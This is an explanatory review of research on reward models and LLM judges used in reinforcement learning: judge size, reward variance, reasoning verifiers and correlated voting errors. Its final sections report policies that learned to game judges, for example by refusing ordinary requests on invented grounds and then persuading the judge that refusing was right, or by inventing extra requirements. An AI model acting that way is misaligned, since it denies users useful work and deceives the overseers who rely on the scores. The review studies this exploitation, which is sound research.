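Conventional reward models gained less from size in the same experiments. A Skywork model with 27 billion parameters trained better policies than one with 8 billion in all four cases, but by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. The earlier *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) found that a 32-billion-parameter reward model trained better policies than a 9-billion-parameter one on mathematics, science and code, but the smaller model did clearly better on AlignBench, which tests open-ended requests. One suggested explanation is that the larger model overfitted the noise in people's preferences. This would fit the pattern in WorldPM, where size helped with correctness more than with taste.

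### Judges of creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judge size on short-story writing, where quality is entirely a matter of taste. Using Qwen3 models throughout, they first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, and trained judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels. At each size they trained an answer-only judge by supervised fine-tuning, which shows it the correct verdicts, and a reasoning judge with GRPO, which rewards it when its reasoning ends in the correct verdict.

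The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and learned through online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the judge picked the better one, and the DPO loss raised that story's probability relative to the other's. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and training skipped the pair if the two verdicts canceled out. The reference judge compared snapshots of the policies taken every ten steps, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

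Judges larger than the policy trained better models. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the average rating of the policy's five best snapshots from 1467 to 1630. With that difference, the reference judge should prefer stories from the policy trained with the larger judge about 72% of the time. Ratings rose less consistently with the size of reasoning judges, and the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge (1488) finished slightly ahead of the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge (1437).

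Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula in which each doubling in the size of the policy or the judge adds a fixed number of points. The percentages in the table are the win rates that correspond to these gains.

| Type of judge | Gain per doubling of the policy | Gain per doubling of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 176 Elo (73%) | 136 Elo (69%) |
| Reasoning | 119 Elo (66%) | 116 Elo (66%) |

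The fit accounts for 95% of the variation in ratings, but it uses six coefficients to describe only 16 combinations of policy and judge, and it is less accurate for individual increases in model size. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, it implies a gain of 136 points when the answer-only judge grows from 4 to 8 billion parameters, but the measured gain was 46. When the judge grows from 8 to 14 billion, it implies a gain of about 110, and the measured gain was 117. The fit also doesn't show whether a developer should enlarge the policy or the judge. With answer-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge reached 1645, against 1513 with the sizes swapped. With reasoning judges, the larger policy and smaller judge reached 1402, against 1488 with the sizes swapped.

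### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

Reasoning judges were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size on the fixed test set, but training with the answer-only judge produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead in peak Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) |
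| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) |

The average lead is 126 points, and five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons between stories. Raychev and colleagues ran each combination once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

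Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between versions of the same judge. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge started at 59.7% accuracy and reached 79.2% after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300. However, the version from step 250 trained a better policy than the version from step 300. This was one comparison in a smaller experiment, which used 40,000 prompts instead of the usual 90,000.

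Policies trained by reasoning judges also tended to decline more after their peak. They lost 130 points on average by the end of the run, compared with 60 for policies trained by answer-only judges. One run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge shows clear overoptimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501.

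Larger policies reached this point earlier. Under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies were still near their best when training ended around step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Under the answer-only judge of the same size, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner. That would be more worrying than the finding by Gao and colleagues that two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. But larger policies may also peak earlier because they move further from their starting point with each step. The surviving KL records from these runs are too smoothed and incomplete to distinguish between these explanations.

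The ranking of the two judge types depends heavily on the reference judge, which is itself an answer-only model trained by the same method as the answer-only judges. If they share biases that people don't, the policies trained by answer-only judges were overrated. As a check, a different model, Qwen3-235B, compared stories from the best snapshots in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. The two judge types were also trained by different methods, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of GRPO. A study from Meta and Yale, which used another reference judge, found that reasoning judges did better.

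This objection applies less to the findings on judge size, because they compare judges of the same type. But a larger judge may just be better at imitating the 32-billion-parameter reference, and part of the gain would then disappear with a different reference. Raychev and colleagues tested only creative writing with trained judges, and a high rating there did not guarantee variety. When the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the best snapshot opened with the same line. A judge that is shown only two stories at a time can't detect that hundreds of others begin the same way.

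### How an accurate grader can teach slowly

Static accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a grader scores two outputs, but most reinforcement learning algorithms use the size of that gap. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the consequences through reward variance, the variance of a grader's scores across the current policy's outputs for the same prompt. If this variance is close to zero, every output earns about the average reward, so the gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the policy, almost vanishes even if the grader ranks the outputs perfectly.

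Suppose a policy gives one of four answers to a prompt, each with 25% probability, and an ideal grader would score them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two other graders score them from 0 to 1.

| True mark | Grader A | A minus its average | Grader B | B minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.015 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.005 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.52 | +0.005 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.53 | +0.015 | 0.80 | +0.40 |

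Grader A ranks all six pairs correctly. Grader B gets one pair wrong, the two worst answers, so its accuracy is 83%. But A's reward variance is 0.000125 and B's is 0.1, 800 times as large. A could still give very different scores to answers that this policy almost never writes, such as gibberish and excellent answers.

In the basic form of policy-gradient training, each answer has an adjustable number, its logit, that determines its probability. One step changes the logit by

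step size × probability of the answer × (score − average score)

With a step size of 1, Grader B lowers the worst answer's logit by 0.05 and raises the best answer's by 0.10. Grader A changes both by less than 0.004. The average true mark, initially 2.5, rises by about 0.075 with B and 0.003 with A. Grader B therefore improves the policy 24 times as fast at the start, although it is less accurate.

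Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the proxy.

They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and normalising all graders' rewards to the same scale. One grader kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but placed the scores closer together, so it had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. It raised the true reward more slowly than trained reward models that ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of these imperfect graders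 worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect graders and could fall.

A reward model's accuracy also depended on which outputs it was tested on. A reward model trained only on other models' outputs ranked 76% of pairs of such outputs correctly, compared with 63% for one trained on the policy's own outputs. On pairs written by the policy, the first scored 59% and the second 66%, and the second also had twice the reward variance. A standard benchmark, built from other models' outputs, would have favoured the reward model that was worse at grading the policy's outputs. In another experiment with public reward models, the best choice varied from one policy to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

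High reward variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and true reward didn't rise with it. After one pass through the data in the main experiment, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, largely because the experiment included a perfectly accurate grader designed to have low variance. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate grader is always the best choice for best-of-n, which uses only the grader's ranking.

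How much this argument applies depends on the algorithm. GRPO's normalisation would rescale Grader A's scores to advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. These are about as large as Grader B's, so the model would no longer learn more slowly from A, but normalisation would also magnify any small errors in A's scores by the same factor.

Online DPO discards the gaps and keeps only the verdicts, so reward variance can't directly explain why accurate reasoning judges trained models whose stories were rated lower. Raychev and colleagues suggest instead that two judges with the same error rate can push the policy in different directions, because a wrong verdict reverses the training signal for that pair and some pairs move the policy much more than others. The judges also skip different pairs when their verdicts conflict. The researchers didn't have the data to measure either effect.

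### When a small grader is enough

The benefit of a larger grader can shrink quickly when the task gives it something definite to check. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, using Qwen2.5 graders of four sizes. The model's score on the visual search benchmark V* rose from 69.1% before training to 80.1% with a 7-billion-parameter grader, 85.9% with 14 billion, 88.0% with 32 billion and 90.1% with 72 billion. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added 5.8 points, but the next two steps added only 2.1 points each, even though both slightly more than doubled the grader's size.

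*DRT* (2026) gave its graders a list of reference steps to check the policy's reasoning against. With this list, every grader with at least 14 billion parameters trained a policy that scored within one point of the one trained with the largest, 235-billion-parameter grader. Only the 8-billion-parameter grader fell further behind. The largest grader still produced the most concise reasoning.

In Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *LongR*, the verifier's task was narrower still. The policy answers questions about long documents and quotes relevant passages as it reasons. An answer key supplies the reward for the final answer, and a frozen language model supplies an extra reward for each quotation:

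reward = 1 − (loss on the quotation given the question and document) ÷ (loss on the quotation alone)

The loss measures how hard it is for the verifier to predict the passage word by word. If the loss is 3.0 for the passage alone and 0.6 with the question and document, the reward is 0.8. A common phrase is about as predictable without the document as with it, so it earns little reward. The verifier only has to estimate probabilities, not decide whether an answer is correct.

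| Policy | Answer key only | With 1.7B verifier | With 4B verifier | With 32B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30.4 | 35.1 | 35.4 | 36.1 |
| 8B | 32.8 | 34.6 | 36.2 | 36.8 |

The scores are percentages on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Replacing the 4-billion-parameter verifier with a 32-billion-parameter one raised each policy's score by about 0.6 points, or about three questions. Yu and colleagues chose the 4-billion-parameter verifier to save computation. Compared with training on the answer key alone, the largest verifier raised the smaller policy's score by 5.7 points, and the 1.7-billion-parameter verifier raised it by 4.7.

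## How much does a verifier gain from reasoning before its verdict?

A developer can improve a generative verifier without making it larger, either by letting it write more before each verdict or by collecting several verdicts on the same solution. On fixed tests, reasoning before the verdict usually raises accuracy, but the gain varies widely with the task and the verifier's training. Extra verdicts help less than they would if their errors were independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes when it judges the same solution again.

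### From a written check to a score

The generative verifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained score a solution by the probability of "Yes" after a written check. This is more useful than a bare verdict when several solutions pass, because the probabilities still rank them. The final score is an average over K checks, where P₁ is the probability of "Yes" after the first check, and so on:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K) ÷ K

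In one example, a solution simplifies −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. A conventional scoring model gave this solution 0.827. The generative verifier's scores averaged 0.438 across its checks, so many checks missed the mistake or were inconclusive, and a single check could easily have passed the solution.

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifier on checks written by another language model, which was shown a correct solution so that it could spot errors more easily. They kept only the checks that reached the right verdict, and left the correct solution out of the training examples because the verifier wouldn't have one in use. When a 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among solutions by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of grade-school problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Much of that rise comes from having many solutions to choose from, so it doesn't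 measure the benefit of reasoning. A fairer test compares two verifiers with the same base model and similar training data, only one of which reasons before its verdict.

### DeepSeek-GRM

Liu and colleagues made such a comparison with DeepSeek-GRM, their 27-billion-parameter grader based on Google's Gemma 2. For each request, the grader first writes its own criteria for a good answer. It then uses these criteria to write a critique of each answer before scoring it.

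A preliminary experiment suggested that the quality of the principles matters. On one set of difficult chat comparisons, the untrained Gemma model picked the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles and 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. It reached 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep only those that had led to correct verdicts. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the grader in two stages to write better principles.

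The first stage, rejective fine-tuning, uses questions whose best answer is already known. A model grades the answers to each question several times. The developers discard every attempt that does not give the best answer the highest score, along with questions the model gets right every time, and fine-tune the grader on the rest. For some attempts, they also tell the model which answer is best, but it then sometimes takes shortcuts in its critique.

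The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The grader receives a reward of +1 when it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. The principles and critiques get no separate reward, so they improve only to the extent that they lead to better verdicts.

At inference time, the grader can judge the same answers many times, with a new answer order and new principles each time, and add up the scores. Before the scores are added, a second model, the meta reward model, can discard the half of the judgments it rates lowest. It is a conventional reward model that estimates whether a set of principles and critiques led to a correct verdict.

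| Grader | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Conventional reward model on the same base | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one random sample | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one output without random sampling | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 8 samples | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 samples with the meta reward model | 72.8 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron-4 reward model (340 billion parameters) | 70.5 |
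| GPT-4o | 71.3 |

With 32 samples and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM scored higher than both GPT-4o and a reward model more than twelve times its size. Voting over 32 samples added 3.1 points compared with one random sample, but only 1.1 points compared with a single output generated without randomness, because random sampling had lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. Filtering the critiques with the meta reward model added another 1.8 points. Keeping only the critique that the meta reward model rated highest gave 71.5, slightly better than voting with all 32.

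The gain from reasoning was also modest. Without sampling, DeepSeek-GRM scored 1.3 points higher than the conventional reward model built on the same base model. Conventional models have since done much better. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 85.8, although on a different set of tests. Carefully curated comparisons may therefore matter more than written critiques.

### The arithmetic of voting

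Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and a developer takes the majority of five verdicts. If the errors are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three verdicts are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If a judge has a 70% chance of being right on each item and its five verdicts are independent, majority voting raises accuracy from 70% to about 84%. But if the judge is always right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the other 30%, all five verdicts on an item are the same, and voting leaves accuracy at 70%.

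Real judges fall between these extremes, and the correlation between errors, ρ, measures where. If ρ is 0, the errors are independent, and if ρ is 1, they always repeat. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated verdicts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, any number of verdicts is worth at most two independent ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) predicts the accuracy of a majority vote using a model in which the judge's chance of being right varies from item to item. The table applies both formulas to five verdicts from the 70% judge.

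| Correlation of errors | Effective number of verdicts | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 83.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 70.6% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 70.0% |

### How often one judge repeats its mistakes

The measured correlations are mostly at the bottom of this table. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. They collected ten verdicts on each answer and checked them against human labels. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no clear relationship with model size or with whether the model reasons by default.

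Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately misleading comparisons. When they assumed independence, their predictions of majority-vote accuracy on this test were typically off by 7.8 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation cut the error to 0.8 points, which is good evidence for the model behind the table.

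Voting helps more when a judge's verdicts are unstable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds larger gains from voting on coding tasks than on research reports, and attributes the difference to less stable verdicts on code. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also reports gains from repeated evaluation, from a finer score scale, and from judging each criterion separately. The last two change what the verifier does, so they may correct errors that repetition can't.

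Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, studied models that score their own solutions, with 128 solutions per problem. Take one correct and one incorrect solution, and let p be the probability that the incorrect one scores at least as high. They split this error into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is squared bias, and the second is variance, which measures how much the ranking changes from one evaluation to the next. Suppose a model misranks one pair 30% of the time and another pair 70% of the time. Its average error is 50%, made up of 29 points of squared bias and 21 points of variance. If the model instead takes a majority vote over thousands of evaluations, it almost always ranks the first pair correctly and the second incorrectly. The extra computation makes its rankings more consistent, but the average error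 is still 50%, all of it now from bias.

In experiments with two open models on mathematics, code and puzzles, variance generally fell with more evaluations, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating these trends, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. Comparing solutions helped more than scoring them one at a time. When the models scored random groups of four together, peak accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than with the best competing method on mathematics and puzzles, and about the same on code. Even then, the model often failed to pick a correct solution when one was available, and its accuracy was on average 14.3 points below that of a perfect selector.

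### Panels of different judges

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) recommends using a panel of different models as judges, because it found that scores varied about 15 times as much between five judges as between two runs of the same judge. A panel might be a better use of the same computation than one judge that repeats its mistakes, but judges can give different scores and still share many of their errors.

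Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority label of 100 people as the reference. The judges tended to make the same errors, so the nine were worth only 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, and on a second dataset the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first dataset, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Some of these items may have debatable labels, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. However, the panel was also worth only about two independent judges on comparisons from RewardBench, and the judges still tended to make the same errors when they reasoned step by step.

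Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models were worth 3.75 independent judges on the same pairs, but that didn't make up for their lower accuracy. Their majority was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models. A panel of six frontier and five open models was worth the most, at 3.83, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, still slightly less often than that of the three frontier models.

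### Which parts of a verifier's training matter

Voting doesn't replace good training either. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five without running any of them. They determined the right answer by running the programs on tests, not by asking another model. The training programs came from weaker models and included obvious failures. The evaluation also covered programs from stronger models, near-correct programs, and programs with misleading modifications. Random guessing picks the correct program 32.1% of the time.

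Their full recipe has three main parts: the verifier reasons at length before its verdict, it learns from verdicts it has just produced rather than from a fixed dataset, and it learns from its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones. The table shows average accuracy at each limit on reasoning length in training, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Reasoning in training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
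|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Up to 4,000 tokens | 37.8% | 51.3% | 62.7% |
| Up to 8,000 tokens | 42.6% | 56.8% | 68.9% |
| Up to 16,000 tokens | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |

Long reasoning added 9 points for the smallest verifier and 26 for the largest. The verifiers in the first row also started from a different base model that wasn't trained in long reasoning, so the gain from the first row to the second isn't due only to reasoning style. Comparisons among the other three rows don't have this problem.

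Learning from fresh verdicts, by contrast, helped larger verifiers less. Replacing it with DPO on a fixed dataset lowered the score by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but only 6.7 at 14 billion. The small DPO verifier did worse than chance, mainly because only 43% of its outputs contained a readable verdict. At 14 billion parameters, DPO could be a sensible compromise, since each training step took less than a fifth as much compute. Leaving wrong verdicts out of training lowered the score by about 12.6 points at every size and made training less stable for the larger verifiers.

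Venkatkrishna and colleagues then tested whether voting over up to eight outputs could compensate for a missing part of the full recipe. Voting narrowed some gaps. The small DPO verifier improved considerably, largely because eight outputs were more likely than one to include a readable verdict. But a verifier trained without wrong verdicts did worse with eight votes than the full-recipe verifier did with one, and DPO verifiers also remained behind. Verifiers that wrote only short explanations gained almost nothing from voting, as one would expect if they repeat the same errors across outputs.

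The differences also appeared in a practical test, in which 21 verifiers each chose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 programming problems. Random selection solved 15.6% of the problems and perfect selection 26.2%. Selection by the verifiers solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, so the best verifier came close to perfect selection.

### Verifiers that use tools

A verifier that reasons only in text can make arithmetic mistakes in its own check. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifier a Python interpreter and had it check each solution in two directions. The forward check starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the last. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets all the conditions of the problem. In each direction, the verifier plans its checks, carries them out, with code where useful, and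 gives a verdict. The score combines the probability of the word "True" from the two directions.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues first fine-tuned their verifier on 15,000 example checks that had reached the right verdict, then trained it with GRPO on another 50,000 examples, rewarding correct verdicts. They tested it by having it choose the best of 128 solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems with known answers.

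| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B (no reasoning) | 53.8% | 87.6% | 36.7% |
| Process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, ordinary reasoning | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, two-way checks with Python | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |

The tool-using verifier beat the Skywork model by 25.2 points on MATH500, but Qwen3 with ordinary reasoning already beat Skywork by 18.6. Skywork is a general preference model, so it isn't the toughest comparison for mathematics. The remaining 6.6 points come from the two-way checks, the extra training and the tool together. The interpreter explains only part of this gain, because a version without Python still clearly beat ordinary Qwen3, and the full version ran code only 1.6 times per solution on average. The AIME gain is only five problems out of 30 (16 solved against 11).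 On the easier GSM8K problems, the process reward model did better without writing out any check. The full procedure also used more than three times as many tokens as ordinary reasoning (8,349 against 2,560), and those extra tokens could instead be used to generate more solutions.

### Where reasoning does not help

DeepSeek-GRM, which writes out its reasoning before scoring, got 59.8% on PPE Correctness, while a conventional reward model built on the same base model got 66.7%. The questions in this benchmark have objectively right or wrong answers, where one might expect written reasoning to help most. Using 32 samples and the meta reward model raised DeepSeek-GRM's score to 63.2%, which was still lower. It made up for this with an 11-point lead on RMB, a benchmark that covers a broad range of requests. Its low score on PPE Correctness may be because judging an answer against general principles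 is less effective than working through the problem, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

A model that reasons well isn't necessarily a good judge. On 300 examples from RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had gone through only the rejective fine-tuning stage. In *Aletheia*, switching the 7-billion-parameter verifier from short explanations to reasoning of up to 4,000 tokens reduced its accuracy on misleadingly modified programs from 52.2% to 44.0%, but raising the limit to 16,000 tokens increased it to 65.0%.

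Reasoning can also help where answers can't be checked. In the short-story experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the answer-only judges did.

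## Does a reasoning judge hold up better in training?

Reasoning judges usually score higher than answer-only judges on fixed tests, yet in the short-story experiments by Raychev and colleagues, policies trained with answer-only judges were mostly rated higher. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, from a team at Meta and Yale, reports the opposite result. Policies learned to exploit answer-only judges of every size, while policies trained with the larger reasoning judges kept improving according to the reference judge. But when the researchers read the best policy's outputs, they found it had learned to mislead the reference judge too.

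### Training the judges and the policies

Liu, Yu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as their reference judge. It scored answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges based on Qwen3. Answer-only judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation. GRPO then trained them further with this reward:

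reward = 1 − (judge's score − reference judge's score)² ÷ 81

The divisor is the largest possible squared error. A judge that misses by one point loses about 0.01, one that misses by three loses 0.11, and an unreadable score gets a reward of −1. This second stage mostly fixed formatting. After distillation alone, 5–10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because the text never stopped. GRPO cut this to less than 1%. The reasoning judges therefore learned most of what they know about grading by imitating the reference judge.

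The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B as policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. For example, a judge that puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8 gives a reward of 7.4, so two rollouts can get different rewards even if both rewards would round to 7. The reference judge graded each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts during training.

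### Rising scores from both judges

Almost every policy eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. For policies trained with answer-only judges, the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, much as larger reward models did for Gao and colleagues, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall.

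Answer-only judges can also fail when the standard is exact answers instead of a reference judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics problems with frozen judges that answered yes or no immediately. The judges accepted more and more answers, while the policies' accuracy on new problems stayed flat or fell.

The reference judge's scores for policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Scores for policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked and then declined, but the peak was higher and the decline less severe than with the answer-only judge of the same size.

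Liu, Yu and colleagues suspected from the sudden acceleration that the policies had learned a new way to score highly. They read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests on invented grounds, then added text meant to persuade the judge that refusing was correct. The outputs were useless to the person asking, but the reference judge gave them high scores.

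The researchers had seen answers written to manipulate the score in earlier trials, so they had already warned the judge about them in its instructions. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still didn't detect it.

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above two far more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. The two Qwen policies didn't do as well, which the researchers tentatively attribute to differences between the base models. The detailed inspection covered Llama policies, so it is unclear how much of the Qwen policies' improvement was also deceptive.

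A smaller experiment used judges that compare two answers instead of scoring one. Each rollout's reward depended on how often it beat the others in its group. A Llama policy trained this way with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where OpenAI's o3 scored 86.8%. The policy had also learned to manipulate the comparison, for example by making the request appear to include extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's.

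### Why the reference judge missed it

Both judges' scores rose while the Llama policy's answers became useless, so a high reference score did not mean a better policy. A developer looking only at the scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

Distillation may have made this more likely. A judge trained to imitate another model's reasoning may also copy its weaknesses, so an output that fools the copy may also fool the original. An answer-only judge probably makes more errors that the reference judge doesn't share and can therefore detect. Liu, Yu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it can't be complete, because the same outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges. Some of these weaknesses must therefore be common to different language models.

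It is also unclear whether the slow early gains were real. The example the researchers published comes from step 1,100, after the sharp rise, and they did not compare it with earlier outputs. A reasoning judge may have improved the policy for several hundred steps before the policy learned the exploit. If so, stopping earlier would have helped, but the reference judge's scores did not show when to stop.

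### Similar agreement, different outcomes

The researchers measured how well each judge matched the reference judge with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

For numerical scores, disagreement is usually measured as the average squared difference, so large differences count much more than small ones. The table gives alpha multiplied by 100, so perfect agreement is 100 and chance agreement is 0. "Distilled" means the judge learned from the reference judge's reasoning.

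| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, GRPO only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled | 89.3 | Kept rising |

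The distilled 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge less often than the answer-only 14-billion-parameter judge did, but only the policies trained with the distilled judge kept gaining. Agreement on a fixed test set therefore did not predict which judges the policies would exploit in ways the reference judge could detect.

The clearest comparison is between the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained with GRPO alone. Both wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and their agreement scores were almost identical (85.9 and 86.0). But the policies trained with the GRPO-only judge earned high rewards from it and not from the reference judge, much like those trained with answer-only judges. The judges therefore needed to learn from the reference judge's reasoning, not only write out their own.

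Rubrics did not have the same effect, and the policies still exploited an answer-only judge that used them. The reference judge wrote specific criteria for each instruction, and the answer-only judge used them both in its own training and when grading the policies. The rubrics raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but added only 1.9 points after fine-tuning. A KL penalty on the policy didn't prevent the exploitation either.

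Fine-tuning the judge also mattered. When Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters served as the reasoning judge without fine-tuning, the rewards it gave the policies rose quickly, but their scores from the reference judge improved little.

### Longer reasoning

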